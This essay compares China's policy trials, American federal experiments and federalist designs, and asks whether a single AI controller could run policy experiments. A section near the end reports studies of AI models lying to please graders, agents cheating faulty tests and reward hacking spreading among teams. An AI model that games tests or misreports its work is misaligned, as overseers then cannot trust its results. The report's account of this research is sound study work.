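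This would matter little if the ministries allowed for it when they judged the results. To test whether they did, Wang and Yang looked for test sites that had simply been lucky.

Chinese counties earn a lot of money by releasing farmland for building. How much they earn depends partly on terrain, since steep land is hard to build on, and partly on national interest rates, which affect the demand for property. When rates change, a flat county's income changes more than a hilly one's. This has nothing to do with whether a policy being tested, such as a new kind of crop insurance, works, so a careful evaluator would ignore any improvement that extra income paid for.

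The ministries did not fully do so. If a participating county's land revenue doubled in one year because of such luck, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. That would raise an even chance to about 53%, a small effect, but luck should have had no effect at all. Lobbying could also explain the increase, because counties with more money may have pushed harder for their policies.

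A second test used changes of leadership during a trial. If the new leader had much more to gain from promotion than the old one, the policy was about 7 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement, because an ambitious leader may have found real improvements to the policy. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), concludes that the central government is "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting its experiments.

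Policies raised economic growth much less outside the test sites. Their measured effect fell by 74%, so a policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in a trial would add about a quarter of a point elsewhere. Counties that resembled the test sites gained the most, so testing policies in rich places tends to produce national policies that suit rich places.

One reform let counties deal directly with their province over money, bypassing the city government. It eventually covered 1,246 counties in more than ten waves. The first counties were much richer than average, and later ones were poorer. Rich counties grew faster under the reform and poor ones did worse, and Wang and Yang project that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. After two years, the reform would have looked like a success. It ended in 2015 without going national, so extending the trial to more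 varied counties may have prevented a mistake.

Wang and Yang do not estimate whether China would have done better without trials. Even a biased trial can stop a policy that fails in the richest counties despite extra funding.

### Local inventions and central orders

Most new policies in China began with local governments rather than as ministry trials. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, searched 3.7 million documents to trace 115,679 policies in use between 2004 and 2020 back to the first government that mentioned them, which was a local one in about 82% of cases. Nearly a third of these local policies never spread, and about a quarter became national policies or official trials.

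Ambitious officials came up with many of the new policies. Because China moves its local leaders around, Luo and colleagues could compare the leader's influence with that of the place. Differences between leaders explained about five times as much of the variation in innovation as differences between places. After the official who had launched a policy left, it spread to other places about 42% more slowly. The policy itself hadn't changed, so the official's promotion, rather than the policy's results, probably accounted for much of its earlier spread.

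Leaders with similar backgrounds, who tend to compete for the same promotions, were slightly less likely to copy each other. Shanghai auctions licence plates to limit the number of cars, and Luo and colleagues suggest that rivalry helps explain why Beijing chose a lottery instead. Party loyalty causes a similar problem in American states, so politicians in both countries may avoid a good policy because a rival thought of it.

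Before Xi Jinping took power in late 2012, local leaders who pioneered policies were more likely to win promotion. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and those who quickly carried out central policies did better instead. The number of cities that a typical central policy reached within three years rose from about ten to nearly 30. The share of local policies that came from the centre rose from about 30% to 42%, and local documents followed the centre's wording about twice as closely as before.

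To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues studied policies that promote particular industries. They counted an industry as suited to a place if its suppliers were already there or private investors had already put money into it there. By these measures, the industries the centre promoted were 18–22% less suited to the places that adopted them than the industries local governments chose themselves. Wind power, for example, began in the windy northwest, but central orders later spread it to Hunan and Hubei, where weak winds and poor connections to the grid left some wind farms nearly useless.

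Central direction also had a benefit, because officials no longer minded copying a rival when the policy came from Beijing. The table compares the two effects and includes the losses that Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) report in a later summary of the same research.

| Yearly effect of central direction | Cost of worse match | Benefit of less rivalry | Loss in the 2026 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output (yuan) | 580 billion | 121 billion | 400 billion |
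| Exports (yuan) | 437 billion | 91 billion | 32 billion |
| Patents | 10,486 | 2,194 | about 750 |

The costs are nearly five times the benefits, but the two sets of estimates differ by a factor of about 14 for exports and patents, so the exact amounts are not very reliable. The measures of suitability are also backward-looking, so a policy meant to start a new industry will seem unsuitable almost by definition, because nobody has invested in it yet. Luo and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the centre was no better than local governments at picking industries that later grew. The centre did favour industries important to national security, but Luo and colleagues still found the mismatch after accounting for that.

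The change after 2013 also shows how insecure local experiments are under a single authority. Beijing could get fewer new ideas from local governments simply by no longer promoting the officials who had them. An American president would have much more trouble discouraging state experiments, because governors depend on their own voters.

### Reforms that began out of sight

Chen, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, used Chinese county gazetteers, local chronicles that list the main events of each month. They collected 1.8 million events between 1976 and 2005 from more than 4,800 volumes and matched them to 25 major reforms. They treated a reform as more "bottom-up" if counties had adopted it before the central government approved it, and if it then spread gradually rather than suddenly after a central order.

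Counties far from a railway were more likely to pioneer these reforms. A county's population, output and level of education made no clear difference. China's top leaders also visited these pioneers less often before and during the reforms than they visited the pioneers of centrally sponsored ones. Chen and colleagues infer that remote officials could take risks because Beijing was paying less attention to them.

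Family farming was one of these reforms, and Qian and colleagues use it as an example of a hierarchy experimenting well. The best-known case is the village of Xiaogang in Anhui, where farmers secretly agreed in 1978 to divide the collective's land among their households. No ministry had designed the trial, and the national government contributed mainly by tolerating it and later endorsing it. A ministry choosing sites by the usual methods would probably have picked somewhere richer and better connected, and might not have allowed the trial at all.

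Chen and colleagues also found that bottom-up reforms were associated with faster productivity growth, while centrally sponsored reforms were associated mainly with more investment. This is weaker evidence, because the two kinds of reform cover different policies. A county can start family farming on its own, but it cannot decide how to share taxes with Beijing. Provinces that were about to grow quickly may also have been more ready to reform.

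These reforms depended on the fact that the central government did not see or control everything. An AI controller that could monitor every village would have to deliberately leave gaps in its oversight to allow similar reforms.

### Subsidy races between provinces

China's central government can dismiss any local leader, but it has still found it difficult to stop its regions from competing destructively. Local leaders want growth and tax revenue, so they attract companies with cheap land, tax refunds and subsidies. In November 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered local governments to remove unauthorized tax breaks, but it suspended the order six months later.

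It tried again with rules that took effect in August 2024, which bar local governments from favouring particular companies with tax breaks or subsidies unless national law or the State Council allows it. That December, China's leaders promised to curb "involution", a popular word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. They meant price wars between makers of products such as electric cars and solar panels, as well as local governments' efforts to keep weak producers in business. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop artificial intelligence, computing power and electric cars.

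Local officials chose the same industries partly because Beijing had told them these industries were important. Officials who are promoted for carrying out central priorities will tend to make similar choices, and officials who need local growth will then subsidize the chosen industries. Luo and colleagues found that economic growth still improved a leader's chances of promotion up to 2020, though less than it once had.

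This race differs from tax competition between countries because the centre has the legal power to end it. But the centre also wants the growth and new industries that drive the race. More than ten years after its first order, the centre was still trying to stop practices that its own promotion system encouraged.

### Federal trials in the United States

Central governments can run trials differently from China. Wiseman and Owen (2018) argue in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that American federal agencies often run better experiments than the states do. When states merely adopt different laws, they rarely collect comparable figures or repeat a trial elsewhere, and they differ in so many other ways that nobody can isolate the law's effect. Oklahoma's ice law had all these problems. A federal agency can choose the question in advance, vary the policy deliberately and pay for the measurements.

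Their main example is soil conservation. After farming methods contributed to huge dust storms, the Department of Agriculture built research stations in farming areas around the country and tested ways of keeping soil in place. It adapted the methods to each region and studied how to persuade farmers to use them, for example by supplying some of the materials. Later versions of the programme have produced hundreds of scientific papers.

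Jobs-Plus, another of their examples, was closer to a medical trial. In several cities, researchers drew lots among similar public housing developments, so officials couldn't pick the most promising places. Chinese officials had often done so in their experiments. Residents of the chosen developments got help finding work, and their rents rose less than usual when they earned more. At the three sites that carried out the programme fully, residents earned about 16% more over seven years than people in the comparison developments.

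But federal involvement does not guarantee a good experiment. Wiseman and Owen also discuss Race to the Top, in which states competed for more than $4 billion from the Education Department. States improved their chances by adopting policies the department favoured, such as new ways of evaluating teachers. So many states changed so many policies at once that the official evaluators could not tell, in their 2016 report, whether pupils had learned more as a result.

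Wiseman and Owen do not think the federal government is always the better experimenter, and they warn that it can interfere with useful state trials. American agencies also face outside checks that China's ministries don't. Independent researchers ran the Jobs-Plus trial and published the results, and Congress, the courts and newspapers can all embarrass an agency that hides a failure. It is hard to say how much of the rigour came from central control and how much from people outside it.

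### Which faults come from officials' careers

China's ministries could choose trial sites by lot, fix the budget for each site, and promote officials for accurate reports instead of good results. These changes would remove much of the favouritism and extra spending, and some of the reluctance to copy rivals. They might also reduce the number of new ideas, since many officials invented policies in the hope of promotion.

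Even if every official were honest, adopted policies would tend to do worse nationwide than in their trials, because some would be chosen for lucky results. Suppose a government tests 100 policies. Half of them raise growth by one point and half do nothing, but luck adds or subtracts a point from each result with equal probability. The government adopts the 50 policies that seem to raise growth by at least a point. Their average effect in the trials was 1.5 points, but only half of them work, so their average effect nationwide is 0.5 points, a fall of two-thirds. This probably explains some of the 74% fall that Wang and Yang found. Repeating the trials in new places would expose most of these errors.

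Early sites can also be unusual even when no official is seeking promotion. An American programme mailed households reports on their energy use, and the economist Hunt Allcott found in 2015 that it had saved more energy at its first sites than at later ones. The first power companies to take part served places where the reports worked especially well.

A small trial can also mislead a government about how a policy will work once everyone adopts it. A county that subsidizes a solar factory gains jobs, partly at the expense of other counties. If every county does the same, they produce too many solar panels. A trial in a single county would not reveal this, however carefully the government chose the county, because the harm appears only when others adopt the policy too. Testing whole provinces would help, but there are only 31 of them, and companies sell across their borders.

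Finally, a central experimenter has to decide what counts as success. China's government cared greatly about growth, and its trials did more for business than for rural health care. Villagers who would have preferred a clinic to a factory could not vote the ministry out, and no other Chinese government was running a trial aimed at providing clinics.

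## Whether one AI controller could run its own experiments

Many of the faults in China's trials came from officials who wanted promotion. A single AI controller could give their work to AI systems with no careers to protect. It could then run designed experiments, in which a central authority chooses the sites, variants and measures in order to learn. In some ways these would be better than anything separate governments do.

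### What a central experimenter could do better

Separate governments often duplicate one another's work. If 50 of them each pick one of 50 approaches at random, they will try only about 32 different ones on average. A controller could assign each approach to a different region and then repeat the promising ones elsewhere.

In the earlier example of programmes to stop former prisoners from reoffending, one approach in 20 was good. A good approach looked successful in 80% of places and a bad one in 20%. If a controller with 200 regions tries 50 approaches once each, 11 or 12 will look successful, and most of those will be bad. Suppose it then tests each of them in ten more regions and keeps any that look successful in at least six. This takes about 165 trials and has an 86% chance of finding a good approach and a 6% chance of keeping a bad one. When 50 countries copied one another and tried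 only five approaches, the chance that any of the five was good was 23%.

A controller could also choose regions at random and publish every failure. A useless programme tried in 20 regions will look successful in about four of them by chance. If only those four publish their results, the programme will seem to work everywhere.

Finally, the controller could compensate the region that takes the risk. In the earlier example of 50 states, no state would spend 20 on a trial by itself, even though the trial was worth running for all 50 together. A controller would run it and could give the trial region the 20. Compensation is harder when the harm has no obvious price, such as a wasted year of school.

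A central government doesn't need AI to assign policies at random, as the American Jobs-Plus trial did, or to publish its failures. AI might matter more by changing what the government can know.

### Local knowledge that can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it turns local know-how into data that headquarters can use and lets headquarters handle far more data at once.

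One of their examples is a chain of cafés. Suppose a manager works to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns her café, she can still profit from that knowledge after falling out with the chain. If the chain owns it, she would lose the use of the café and her knowledge would be worth little, so she makes less effort to learn. As long as the knowledge stays in her head, the business does better if she owns the café. If AI can record it and send it to headquarters, who should own the café depends on how much the chain gains by running its cafés together.

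In their model, central ownership is certain to be better if

*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that headquarters can handle. Coordination makes a manager's effort *λ* times as productive, and *α* is the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could get without headquarters. Suppose there are 100 cafés and *α* is a half. If headquarters can handle 20 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 7.6 times as productive before central ownership is sure to be better. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the figure falls to about 1.5.

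Some businesses moved in this direction long ago. In the 1980s, the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to the growing share of sales going to the largest American firms, though this is weaker evidence because firms can grow large for many reasons.

The model applies less well to governments, because a province could not leave a single AI controller the way a café manager can leave the chain. The model also deals mainly with using local knowledge rather than inventing rules that nobody has tried. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local people may keep an advantage in rare situations, where AI has little data to learn from, and that local decisions may work better in times of innovation or uncertainty. Experiments are most useful at those times.

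They expect such exceptions to shrink as AI improves, and they are probably right about facts that somebody already knows. For example, a thermometer in every barn would show the controller which farmer's milk was warm.

### Knowledge that people create by choosing

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for a far future with powerful AI. They accept that AI will get better at combining information, but doubt that it can replace markets in drawing that information out of people. A commuter may not know what a shorter journey is worth to her until she has to choose between two flats. On the stronger view, which they trace to Hayek, the information is "what happens when a market participant is presented with prices and makes choices", so a planner could not collect it beforehand because it would not exist yet.

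If this is right, it applies to any planner that decides for people, however intelligent. But a controller could let people decide many things for themselves. It could leave shops and wages to the market, give its regions different taxes and services, and see where people moved, as in Tiebout's model. The choices would have to be real, because people won't move to a region for its low taxes if they expect the controller to cancel them next year.

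The controller would still decide which kinds of region exist. In a market, someone with an odd idea for a shop needs only enough money to open it. Starting a new government is harder, but each of the nearly 200 existing countries can try an odd idea without asking the others. A controller could imitate this by letting residents propose and run new regions, as long as it did not reject every proposal it thought foolish.

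Goldstein and Salib add that even a perfectly informed AI planner could not improve on an ideal market. They rely on a theorem that, under strict conditions, no one in a competitive market can be made better off without making someone else worse off. At best, a planner would reach an equally efficient result at lower cost. This argument has little bearing on experiments by governments, because governments are most needed where those conditions fail, as they do for cross-border pollution and for public goods such as street lighting.

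### Exploring ideas that look wrong

*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) argues from history that central coordination is good at refining and spreading known methods, while breakthroughs come from many people exploring separately. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving production processes. Japan lost ground when innovation shifted to software. The Soviet Union concentrated its microelectronics in Zelenograd, a centrally run city that could not match Silicon Valley.

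The Soviet case supports a warning about central control better than the Japanese case, because Japan had many competing companies. Frey also credits American antitrust policy, which weakened IBM and broke up AT&T, with making room for the new firms that built the internet. There, a central government protected exploration from powerful companies. An AI controller could do the same if it were willing to let its own favourites lose.

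Frey also objects that a language model trained in 1633 would have insisted that the sun goes round the earth. This is a problem for any system that judges new ideas only by what people have already written, but not for one that can observe the sky through a telescope or run an experiment.

Some obstacles to exploring within one organization come from conflicts of interest. A large company finds it hard to start a business that would take customers from its main product, because the managers of that product resist. AI systems that shared the controller's goals would have no reason to resist. A single owner can also make its own systems compete. In 2019 Google DeepMind trained a league of competing programs to produce AlphaStar, which reached the highest rank in the video game StarCraft II.

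But nobody disputes who won a game. A new institution may look like a failure for years before it does any good, and the controller would have to leave it alone until then. Random changes would not be enough, since most random changes to a tax code are useless. Someone has to work for years on an idea that others reject. If the controller decides both which ideas are bad and which trials go ahead, it may never discover that it misjudged an idea.

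A single AI controller could reserve a tenth of its regions for policies it expected to fail, and let people who disagreed with it choose those policies. This would be technically possible, but it would depend on the controller continuing to tolerate what it saw as waste.

### More ideas than trials

A controller would probably have far more ideas than it could test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions. These findings are self-reported, but Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the same bottleneck and calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science policy.

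Trials of public policy are slower than most laboratory work. Suppose a controller generates 1,000 policies in an afternoon and has 200 regions to test them in. If each trial needs 20 regions for five years, the controller can run ten trials at a time, so testing every policy would take 500 years. If the policies don't affect one another, it can choose the regions for each trial by a separate lottery and run ten trials in every region at once, which cuts the time to 50 years. But policies will often affect one another, because a change in taxes alters what a change in schools does.

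Better technology would not remove these limits. To learn whether a new way of teaching six-year-olds raises their wages as adults, an experimenter has to wait about 15 years for them to grow up. A central experimenter can waste fewer trials than separate governments, but both face this delay.

### Predicting results instead of testing

One way to avoid the delay is to predict what a policy would do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the registered plans for studies, almost all of them randomized trials, and had the models forecast the results. Those results became public only after each model's training data ended.

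Vivalt tested the newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 862 results from 21 papers. Half the forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. A standard deviation measures how much people's outcomes vary, so on a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. Predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a typical error of 0.082 standard deviations. The models could also predict fairly well when their forecasts were likely to be wrong.

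Many of the effects were small, so a guess of zero would often have been close too. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts had about 47% less squared error than always guessing zero, and about 62% less among results where Vivalt could allow for chance variation in the studies themselves. The forecasts are accurate enough to help a controller decide which of its 1,000 policies to test first, but they give it much less reason to skip the tests.

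A more ambitious plan is to test policies on a whole simulated society, with a language model playing each resident. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared simulated people with 59,508 real participants, from 62 countries, in an experiment on 11 ways of changing attitudes and behaviour towards climate change. They also made predictions with two simple statistical models fitted to human data.

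| Average error, in percentage points | Language models | Simple statistical models |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers and actions | 24.3–26.1 | 23.0–23.7 |
| Effect of each intervention | 8.7–9.4 | 4.3–4.4 |

The simulated people were almost as realistic as the statistical ones, but about twice as far off on the effects of the interventions. They did worst on behaviour, acting on their beliefs more consistently than real people do. Among real people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). In one model's simulations the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji asked the model to reason from a psychological theory.

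Li and Ji used small, older models, and newer ones may do better. Vivalt also uses a different method, asking for the effect directly instead of simulating each person. An earlier review, *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), describes research in which models could often predict the direction and relative size of effects but had blind spots where gender, ethnicity or social norms mattered.

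All these tests compare predictions with trials that people had already run, but a new kind of government hasn't been tried. A controller could simulate it a million times, but if the simulated citizens were more obedient than real ones, every run would contain the same error.

### When every trial has the same judge

Repeating a trial does not remove a shared bias, which is an error common to every evaluation. Suppose a controller tests a school reform and scores its effect on children's lives in points. Chance differences between regions throw each trial off by 10 points on average. The evaluator also misjudges this kind of reform by about 5 points, perhaps because it counts test scores and ignores the misery of constant tests. This bias distorts the comparison between regions with and without the reform because it favours one side, whereas an error that raised every region's score equally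 would cancel out.

If the chance errors are independent, averaging 100 trials reduces the noise from 10 points to 1 but leaves the bias of 5 unchanged. Because the two errors are unrelated, the typical total error is the square root of 5² + 1², or about 5.1. If ten evaluators with independent biases each judge ten of the trials, their biases partly cancel, and the typical error of the average judgment falls to about 1.9.

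| Number of trials | One evaluator | Ten with independent biases | Ten with partly shared biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

In the last column, half of the variance in the evaluators' biases comes from something they share, such as training data. Ten evaluators then do little better with 10,000 trials than with 100. Ten identical copies of one AI model would get results no better than those in the first column.

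A controller could therefore keep a large set of internal evaluators with different designs, data and criteria for success. This would help only if their errors were largely independent and the controller took all their verdicts into account. If it instead adopted whichever of the ten verdicts was most favourable to the reform, it would overrate the reform by about 9 points on average, assuming 100 trials and normally distributed errors. That is worse than using one evaluator.

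Separate governments don't guarantee independent judgements, since officials with the same training may make the same errors. But a government that disagrees with the others can act on its own judgement, while an evaluator inside an AI controller can only report its judgement, which the controller may ignore.

### AI systems as trial managers

The controller would also need AI systems to run the trials and a way to judge their work. AI developers already judge models' work during training, when an automated grader scores a model's answers and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to get high scores instead of learning to do the task.

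Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

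A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%, so the model's beliefs about the grader affected its behavior more as training went on. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can do very well on evaluations because it has learned to please evaluators.

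A regional manager like this would behave much like an ambitious Chinese official. If the controller asked for honest reports but rewarded successful trials, the manager would report success. The experiment shows that replacing officials with AI systems would not by itself remove the incentive to make a trial look good. It is not direct evidence about finished products, because developers normally add safety training.

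Managers might also learn bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated to pass the test. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

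Catching cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them went on to cheat anyway. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

If the controller publishes every result in a shared record, managers can learn from one another's failures, but they can also learn how to fake success. Sharing results makes their errors less independent too, and the controller needs them to be independent. Keeping managers apart during a trial and publishing the results only after it ends would reduce the problem.

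Vaid found some ways to reduce cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So cheating doesn't have to spread, at least on programming problems, the only kind Vaid used. But a controller that used one model in every region would have to choose it well, because any weakness in the model would appear in every region.

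### What the controller could not put on trial

A careful controller could test taxes, schools, police forces and even forms of local government. It would have more trouble testing its own authority. Suppose it let one region govern itself for 30 years. If it could take the region back at any time, residents and investors would know that and behave differently from people in an independent country. If it could not take the region back, the region would be independent, and the controller would no longer be in sole charge.

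Even a fair trial of that kind would compare one free region with a world the controller still ran. It would not show how the world would have developed without a controller, because there is only one world to observe.

The standard of success is just as hard to test. Suppose incomes rise by 10% in one region, while in another they stay flat but parents have more time with their children. Better measurement can establish both facts, but not which region did better. The controller could ask evaluators with different values, or hold a vote, but it would still decide which evaluators to appoint and what the vote could change.

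Elections let voters judge how well a government is doing and dismiss rulers who think everything is going well. If residents could dismiss a single AI controller, it would no longer have final authority. If they could not, the controller would treat their dissatisfaction as another experimental result and interpret it by the standard they were objecting to.

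## Ending wars and races while keeping many governments

Many arrangements lie between fully independent countries and a single AI controller. Governments can share an authority for some purposes and stay separate for the rest. A good arrangement would stop wars and destructive races, leave its members free to try different rules, and keep the shared authority from seizing further powers.

### Weingast's conditions

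The political scientist Barry Weingast asked which kinds of federalism make governments compete in useful ways. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that federalism had protected markets in England and the United States by limiting the state's ability to confiscate wealth. Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, restates the conditions for what he calls market-preserving federalism. There must be a hierarchy of governments with defined powers, and:

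1. Lower governments have the main authority over their own economies and public services.
2. Goods, workers and capital can move freely between them.
3. Each government has to live within its means, and nobody bails it out.
4. The central government cannot change or revoke the arrangement at will.

Weingast was writing about economic growth, but each condition also affects whether governments find better rules. The first condition allows governments to differ. India's central government made most of the important economic decisions from independence until the mid-1990s, and Weingast reports that states became more innovative once the central government loosened its control.

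Open trade makes bad policies hurt the governments that choose them. If a province gives one company a monopoly on cement, its builders pay more for cement than builders in neighbouring provinces and lose work to them. If the province can shut out those builders, its government may never notice the harm.

A binding budget has a similar effect, because a government that expects a bailout can keep a failing policy going. Governments also need to gain from success. If a country pools its taxes and divides them equally among its provinces, a province that raises an extra peso of revenue pays the full cost of raising it but gets back only its share. In Argentina, with 23 provinces, that share would be about four centavos. Chinese provinces kept an average of 89% of additional revenue between 1981 and 1992, while Russian cities kept about 10%.

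The fourth condition, that local governments' powers are secure, protects experiments that the centre dislikes. Carlos Salinas, Mexico's president from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the country's governors. In 2007, Weingast thought that China met most of his conditions but doubted that its provinces' powers were secure. His doubt proved justified after 2013, when Beijing stopped rewarding local leaders for new policies.

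The evidence that these conditions cause growth is mostly a comparison of a few large countries. Weingast says that the world's richest nation has almost always been federal for the past three centuries, but he has to count England as federal in practice. His conditions also don't prevent races to the bottom. They include mobile capital and tight budgets, which lead the towns in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model to tax too little.

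A central government could correct such a race, but *State corroding federalism* argues that competition between regions can weaken the centre's ability to enforce its rules. For example, a region might attract companies by helping them hide their profits from national tax inspectors.

### A centre strong enough to be dangerous

In 1964 the political scientist William Riker described a basic problem in designing a federation. The centre needs enough power to provide common goods and stop members from cheating, but if it has too much power, it can absorb the members.

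Suppose ten states agree to pay for a common defence. Contributing costs a state 1 and produces benefits worth 3, which all ten share equally. If everyone contributes, each state gains 2. A state that cheats while the others contribute gains 2.7, so every state is tempted to cheat. If they all cheat, they gain nothing.

States that can see who cheated may deter cheating by threatening to stop contributing too. This is easier when there are few states, the gains from cooperation are large and governments care about the future. If cheating is hard to see, states may need a central body to police them. Suppose a state gains 0.7 by cheating and the central body catches half of all cheats. A fine of 1 makes things worse, because states still gain by cheating and now lose an average of 0.5 each in fines. A fine above 1.4 stops the cheating.

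But the centre can also threaten to fine states that refuse to give it money. The table shows how much it can demand before states would rather cheat, refuse to pay and accept the fine.

| Largest fine | Do states cheat? | Each state's gain if the centre demands nothing | Most the centre can demand | Each state's gain after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | No | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
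| 3 | No | 2 | 2.3 | −0.3 |

With a fine of 1.5, the states are better off in the union even if the centre is greedy, but with a fine of 3, a greedy centre leaves them worse off than if they had never formed the union. If the states could leave freely, the centre could not demand more than 2.

De Figueiredo and Weingast (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, argue that federations last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the centre and the states all have reasons to keep their side of the bargain. One reason for the centre is that the states may resist together. Suppose the centre demands 2.3 from each of ten states. A state that resists loses 0.5, and resistance succeeds only if at least six states join in. If all ten resist, each is better off by 1.8 than if it had met the demand. A state that resists alone loses 0.5 and still has to hand over the 2.3. Each state's choice therefore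 depends on what it expects the others to do, and a constitution can help by defining in advance which acts they should all resist. James Madison predicted in *Federalist* 46 that if the American federal government overstepped its powers, the states would take alarm and act together.

The centre can respond by dividing the states. It could demand 2.3 from four of them, pay the other six 0.5 each, and keep 6.2. The four can't win on their own, and the six are profiting. If the centre chose four new victims at random each year, every state would expect to lose 0.62 a year. A favoured state could then give up its 0.5, spend another 0.5 on resisting, and recover the cost within two years if resistance ended the practice. But if the victims are always the same four, the other six never have a selfish reason to help. Weingast's 1997 article *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of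 the Law* treats the protection of citizens' rights as a similar problem.

Riker thought that political parties could keep the balance. In a later survey, Weingast explains that national leaders who dominate the parties, as in Mexico for much of the twentieth century, can make local leaders surrender power. Local leaders who dominate the parties, as in Brazil in the late 1990s, can make the national government pay their debts. American parties have been more balanced, though Weingast admits that this doesn't explain why some countries get balanced parties and others don't.

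De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, stress that preventing the centre from dominating the regions tends to make it easier for the regions to defy the centre, and vice versa. The first American constitution let Congress ask the states for money but not tax anyone, and states often failed to pay. In Russia in the 1990s, many regions withheld taxes and ignored federal law. Vladimir Putin then rebuilt the centre's power, and in 2004 he ended direct elections for regional governors. These elections returned in 2012, with restrictions on who could run.

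### Three designs

Governments could deal with wars and races through treaties that set minimum standards, a federal layer with a short list of powers, or an AI enforcer that acts only against war and severe spillovers.

| Design | Harms it can stop | Variety it leaves | How members can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with floors | Races among the countries that sign | Anything above the floor | Renegotiate or leave |
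| Federal layer with listed powers | Races, trade barriers and pollution between members, and war if they give up their armies | Anything not on the list | Vote, sue, resist together and sometimes leave |
| AI enforcer | War and catastrophic weapons everywhere | Anything except the weapons and AI systems it forbids | Use whatever procedure its makers built into it |

Treaties leave governments the most freedom, and they are enough to end many races. The global minimum tax, for example, sets a floor under tax rates but lets countries charge more and spend the money as they like. A central authority may not even be necessary. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots and could see who was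 in the wrong place.

Weapons are easier to hide than fishing boats. Assadi suggests that rival countries might one day jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement automatically. But each side would have to trust the other's programmers. In a 2015 contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection programs that were meant to look correct but give false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

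Some writers want a treaty to stop countries from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a treaty might need little enforcement, because no country would want to build superintelligence if it trusted the others not to. Suppose two countries each value mutual restraint at 10, building superintelligence alone at 8, a race at 3, and restraint while the other builds at 0. Each does better by holding back if it thinks the other has more than a 60% chance of doing so. The argument is weakest for leaders who expect to control the system, and they are the ones who most need restraining. If such a leader values building it alone at 12, racing is better whatever the other country does.

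*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies more on verification, with export controls on AI chips and pressure on countries that don't join. The agreement would permit specialized AI and would last only until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Countries could keep experimenting with almost everything else.

### What common rules did in the European Union

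The European Union sets minimum standards for its members and has only the powers that its treaties grant. Members must charge a standard value-added tax of at least 15%, and their rates run from 17% in Luxembourg to 27% in Hungary. They must also guarantee workers at least four weeks of paid leave. The treaties give the Union sole power over only a few subjects, including customs duties, trade policy, and monetary policy for countries that use the euro. It shares power over many others with its members.

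Common rules make policies more alike, but governments can also converge without them. European countries adopted similar COVID-19 restrictions within weeks, although the European Union left those decisions to its members. Members could also choose differently, as Sweden did when it kept its schools open.

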